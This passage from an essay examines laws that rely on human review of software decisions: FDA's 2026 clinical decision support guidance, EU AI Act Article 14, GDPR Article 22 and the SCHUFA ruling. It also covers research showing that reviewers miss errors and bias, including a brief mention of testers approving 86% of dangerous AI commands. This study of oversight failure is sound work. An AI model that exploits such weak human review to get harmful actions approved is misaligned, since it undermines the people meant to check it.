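The developer at the housing association can decide for herself which of the agent's actions need her approval. In medicine, lending and hiring, lawmakers have begun to make that decision, and some rules exempt software from examination because a person reviews its output. In American law, this exemption is most explicit for software that advises doctors.

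### Four conditions in American law

In December 2016 the 21st Century Cures Act removed some clinical decision support software (programs that help clinicians choose a diagnosis or treatment) from the legal definition of a medical device. Software that meets all four of the Act's conditions doesn't need clearance or approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates devices. The FDA explains these conditions in its current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026).

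| Condition | Example that meets it | Example that fails it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. It does not analyse medical images, or signals and patterns from tests or sensors | Using a radiologist's written report | Measuring a nodule on a CT scan |
| 2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information | Using one blood glucose result from a laboratory | Using a stream of readings from a glucose monitor |
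| 3. It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional | Listing asthma treatments for a doctor to consider | Calculating an insulin dose for a patient |
| 4. It is meant to let the professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on it | Showing which guideline applies and how the patient's details match it | Sounding an alarm for sepsis, when she has no time to check |

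Under the fourth condition, human review replaces FDA's own review. FDA recommends that developers meet this condition by stating the software's purpose, its intended users and patients, and the information it needs. They should also describe in plain language how they built and tested the software, including the data they used and the results of any clinical studies. Each recommendation the software makes should come with the relevant facts about the patient and a warning if expected information was missing. FDA wants this background even when the software is complex or proprietary, but developers may use other methods if these also allow independent review.

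The statute refers to what the developer intends the software to enable, so a doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading it does not, by herself, make the product a device.

### What FDA changed in 2026

FDA issued its first final guidance on these conditions in 2022. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) reports that critics, including the current chairman of the Senate's health committee, thought the guidance imposed limits with no clear basis in the statute. FDA replaced the 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and reissued the new version on 29 January with a small correction.

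The main change concerns software that gives a single answer. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) compares the two versions. In 2022, FDA treated software as a device if it offered one specific solution instead of a list of options. FDA still considers that such software fails the third condition, but it now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. One of FDA's examples is a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics.

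Gonzalez and Newberger point out that FDA can withdraw this leniency later, because it did not change its reading of the third condition. They also question whether the agency has put innovation ahead of patient safety. A doctor has to choose when the software shows her three antibiotics, but she can accept a single drug without comparing it to anything. If the software has wrongly ruled out the others, she sees no faulty alternative that might make her suspicious. FDA does not define "clinically appropriate", so the developer has to make the first judgement about when one answer is enough.

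In 2022, FDA considered time pressure and the level of automation under the third condition, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Issues Final Guidance on Clinical Decision Support Software*. It now considers both under the fourth, along with automation bias. FDA reasons that people under time pressure rely on software more because they can't weigh other information.

Gonzalez and Newberger think this makes no practical difference because urgent software was already a device, but it does keep urgent software out of the new leniency, which covers only products that fail the third condition and no other. A program that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease can benefit from the leniency. Faruq and Deoras (2026) show in *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance*, an FDA staff presentation, that the same program remains a device if it predicts an event within 24 hours, because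 it then fails the fourth condition.

The third notable change lets developers disclose less detail. FDA now accepts a summary suited to the intended user and warns against information overload. This is sensible, since participants in the maze experiments ignored explanations that took too much effort to follow. But a shorter summary also makes it easier for a company to leave out a weakness.

### One product that passes and one that fails

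Two of FDA's examples are nearly identical except for what the doctor can look up. In the first, software uses a patient's diagnosis and details such as age to search a database of clinical studies and rank approved chemotherapy drugs. The doctor can read the full report of each study and a short account of its strength. The doctor can also see how the software chose the studies, which ones most closely match the patient, why it ranked the drugs as it did, and the warnings on each drug's label. The decision isn't urgent. FDA does not regard this software as a device.

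In the second example, software ranks treatments for depression by the same method. Its purpose, users and inputs are clear, and the decision is again not urgent. However, the doctor can't read the full studies, and the software doesn't identify the closest matches or show the warnings. FDA says the doctor cannot independently review the recommendation, so the software is a device.

The distinction makes sense because a doctor using the first product could discover that the top-ranked drug ranks first because of a small study of much younger patients. But she may not look. FDA expects her to have enough time and training to assess the studies, but the physicians who missed two-thirds of the planted errors in drafted messages also had the training.

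Another example, closer to the problem of an upstream model, is software that analyses medical records, including mammogram reports, and suggests follow-up options. The developer trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites. The FDA still treats it as a device because doctors can't tell which information it uses, whether the developer tested it on separate data, or which variables most influenced a recommendation.

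A company that builds such a product on a rented language model could disclose its inputs and test results. It would struggle to disclose the rest, because it may not know what data the supplier trained the model on and cannot reliably find out which facts led to an answer. It might argue that the real basis for the answer is the medical guideline shown beside it. That argument is fairly strong if the model only finds and copies the relevant passage, but much weaker if the model also ranks the treatments, since the guideline may support all of them without explaining the order.

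FDA has begun to consider upstream models directly, but only in devices. National Law Review's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes an August discussion paper in which FDA raises the possibility of monitoring the underlying model after a product goes on sale. FDA also suggests a "competency assessment", modelled loosely on doctors' training, with benchmark tests followed by confirmation in clinical use. The paper sets no policy, and FDA is taking comments until 19 October. Even if FDA adopted these ideas, they would not apply to software that meets the four conditions, although a supplier can also replace the model behind that software.

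### What Article 14 asks of an overseer

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as many used in hiring and education, in addition to safeguards on matters such as accuracy, data quality and record-keeping. Under Article 14, companies that supply these systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The supplier can build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the organisation using it to put in place.

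The European Commission's *Article 14*, in its current official text, requires that an overseer be able to understand what the system can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. To the same extent, the overseer must be able to ignore or reverse that output and stop the system safely. A recruiter who needs her director's permission to reject a system's shortlist would probably lack the power that Article 14 requires, however well she understood the system.

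The article names automation bias. Overseers must be able to "remain aware" that they may rely too much on the system, especially when it gives information or recommendations for a human decision. This is more explicit than most oversight rules, but awareness is a modest aim. A supplier could respond with a training slide or an on-screen warning, and neither shows that the recruiter will notice a bad recommendation. The Behavioural Insights Team found that a version of its chatbot that mentioned AI's risks did not reduce people's trust in AI.

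Article 14 has a stricter rule for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by comparing faces on camera with a database. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it.

A face-recognition system searches for the most similar face, so its false matches will include many lookalikes. A second reviewer adds little if both reviewers accept the same false matches. Showing the second reviewer the first one's decision could make their errors overlap even more, which is a good reason for the rule to require that they review matches separately.

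The two-person rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under EU or national law. A false match in these fields can lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border, so a country that uses this exception gives up the second check where an error may do the most harm.

The high-risk rules do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amendment came into force on 27 July. Under the new dates given in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone systems in fields such as biometrics, employment, education and migration must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products under EU safety law must comply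 from 2 August 2028. The amendment did not change the wording of Article 14.

### When a person's part is too slight to count

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to face a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions required by a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

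The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a person. If a bank employee makes the decision, the bank can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply. European data protection authorities have tried to close this loophole in their guidelines, which require meaningful involvement from someone who has the authority and competence to change the decision and considers all the relevant data.

The EU's Court of Justice considered a related argument in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates scores that predict whether people will repay their debts. A lender refused someone a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, and the applicant asked the agency to explain its score. SCHUFA gave only general information, citing trade secrecy, and argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

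The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a consumer's loan in almost all cases. If only the bank's refusal had counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have had to explain the score to the applicant, and the bank could not have explained it.

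In April 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on a dispute between Uber and drivers whose accounts the company had deactivated. Uber said its staff reviewed such cases, but the court found that their role was little more than symbolic.

These courts looked at how much influence people had in practice, whereas the FDA rule depends largely on how the developer designs and describes the product. If hospital doctors almost always accepted a program's first-ranked treatment, a European court might well conclude that the program was making the decisions. Under the American rule, the same program could remain outside the FDA's control because its developer had made the studies available.

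A reviewer's influence on decisions is still a poor measure of whether review works. Suppose a bank's staff overrule one score in ten by choosing applications at random. Their review would look less symbolic than that of colleagues who read every file carefully and overrule one in a hundred, but their decisions would probably be worse. The SCHUFA test can identify reviewers who have no real part in the decision, but it can't show whether the others correct mistakes.

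### Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green argues that rules that rely on human review can do harm. He examined 41 policies. Some restrict fully automated decisions, some require that officials be able to overrule the algorithm, and some require officials' involvement to be meaningful. Green argues that all three approaches depend on people recognizing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which research suggests they can't do reliably.

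His second point is that if oversight doesn't work, a rule requiring it gives false reassurance and makes a faulty system easier to adopt. A council that would hesitate to let software rank families for emergency housing may go ahead once it can promise that an official will make the final decision. When the software ranks a family too low, the council and the supplier can blame the official who approved the ranking, even though that official had the least control over the software's design.

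Green proposes replacing this with what he calls institutional oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, a government agency would have to justify using one at all for that decision and provide evidence that any human oversight it plans works. The public could then examine these justifications, and the agency could proceed only after democratic approval. In the housing example, the council would have to test whether its officials notice badly ranked families before relying on them to do so.

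People in the process can do more than catch errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) describes several other roles, including taking responsibility, slowing a process down and treating the person affected with dignity. A family may reasonably want to explain its situation to a person, even one who is no more accurate than the software. These other roles don't justify a rule whose stated purpose is to prevent errors, however, and Crootof and her colleagues want lawmakers to be clear about which role a person is supposed to fill.

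Others accept that oversight often fails and try to specify when it could succeed. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sterz, Baum and colleagues argue that an overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant information, enough self-control to do the job and intentions that suit the role. Article 14 covers the first two conditions fairly well but does less to secure the last two, which may be missing when an overseer is tired or her manager rewards her for speed.

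Green's claim about people's abilities is probably too general. In the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled, people and AI did better together than either did alone when people were the stronger partner, and the right display helped people catch far more errors in the mazes. But these results support his demand for evidence, because they show that the value of review varies widely with the task and the design. Requiring public approval for every tool is harder to defend. It suits a system that ranks homeless families, but approving a program that sorts a small council's post could take more effort than the program would ever save.

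### Whether overseers correct bias

Article 14's duties don't apply until December 2027, so nobody has yet studied overseers working under them. The closest evidence comes from experiments on the same kinds of decisions.

In *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre had 1,400 professionals in Italy and Germany make hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from an AI. Some received advice from a system that discriminated and others from one designed to be fair. Both groups were equally likely to follow the advice, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI.

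*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) found an even stronger influence in an American experiment where 528 people chose between job applicants. Without AI, or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference, participants chose applicants of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured the same group in up to 90% of cases. Taking a test of unconscious associations beforehand raised the chance of choosing applicants who didn't fit racial stereotypes by 13%. The participants were not recruiters making real hires, so the size of the effect could be quite different in a real office.

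Human review can miss bias because a reviewer sees one case at a time. Suppose a system recommends 60 of 100 qualified men for interview and only 40 of 100 equally qualified women. Each rejection may look reasonable, because most applicants have some weakness that could explain it. A recruiter who reads every file carefully could miss the pattern, but counting the results would reveal it in minutes. To catch this kind of bias, requiring someone to examine the records regularly is likely to work better than requiring someone to approve each decision.

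Neither experiment measured how well professionals catch ordinary factual mistakes. Evidence from 2026 on this comes mainly from reviewers without such a legal duty, including Anthropic's testers, who approved 86% of dangerous commands. A legal duty might make people more careful, or it might just make them keep better records.

### What would count as proof

| Rule | What can show that review is possible or took place | What could show that it works |
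|---|---|---|
| FDA's fourth condition | The sources, inputs and patient details available to the doctor | Usability testing, which developers "may need" in some cases |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Controls, instructions and a trained overseer with authority | Article 14 names no test |
| AI Act, two-person check | A log naming the people who verified the match | Article 14 names no test |
| GDPR, Article 22 | A reviewer who has real influence on the outcome | Article 22 names no test |
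| Green's proposal | A description of the planned oversight | Evidence gathered before the agency adopts the system |

The log in the third row comes from a separate part of the AI Act. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12* reproduces the requirement, which also makes the system record the search period, the database and the input that led to a match. An investigator could use this log to find out who confirmed a false match, but not whether they studied the two faces. California's SB 524 comes closer to providing useful evidence because it makes police keep the AI's first draft, though it doesn't require anyone to compare that draft with the signed report.

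Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", which gives a regulator grounds to ask for results. Technical standards may eventually define how to measure them. Until then, it is unclear whether a regulator would have to accept a well-designed screen and a training certificate from a supplier instead.

FDA's usability testing could come closest to proving that human review works, but the guidance doesn't specify what a test should measure. A developer might ask doctors whether they understand the display, and most could say yes without noticing any bad recommendations. A better test would give doctors realistic cases in which some recommendations are wrong, including a few that leave out the best treatment, and count how many they correct. If they corrected 36 of 40 errors, their true correction rate would plausibly lie between about 76% and 97%, assuming the errors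 were independent and typical of the software's real ones. The test should also include plenty of correct recommendations, so that errors aren't unrealistically common and the developer can see how often doctors reject good advice. The developer would need to repeat the test when the supplier replaces the upstream model, because doctors who caught the old model's mistakes might not catch the new one's.
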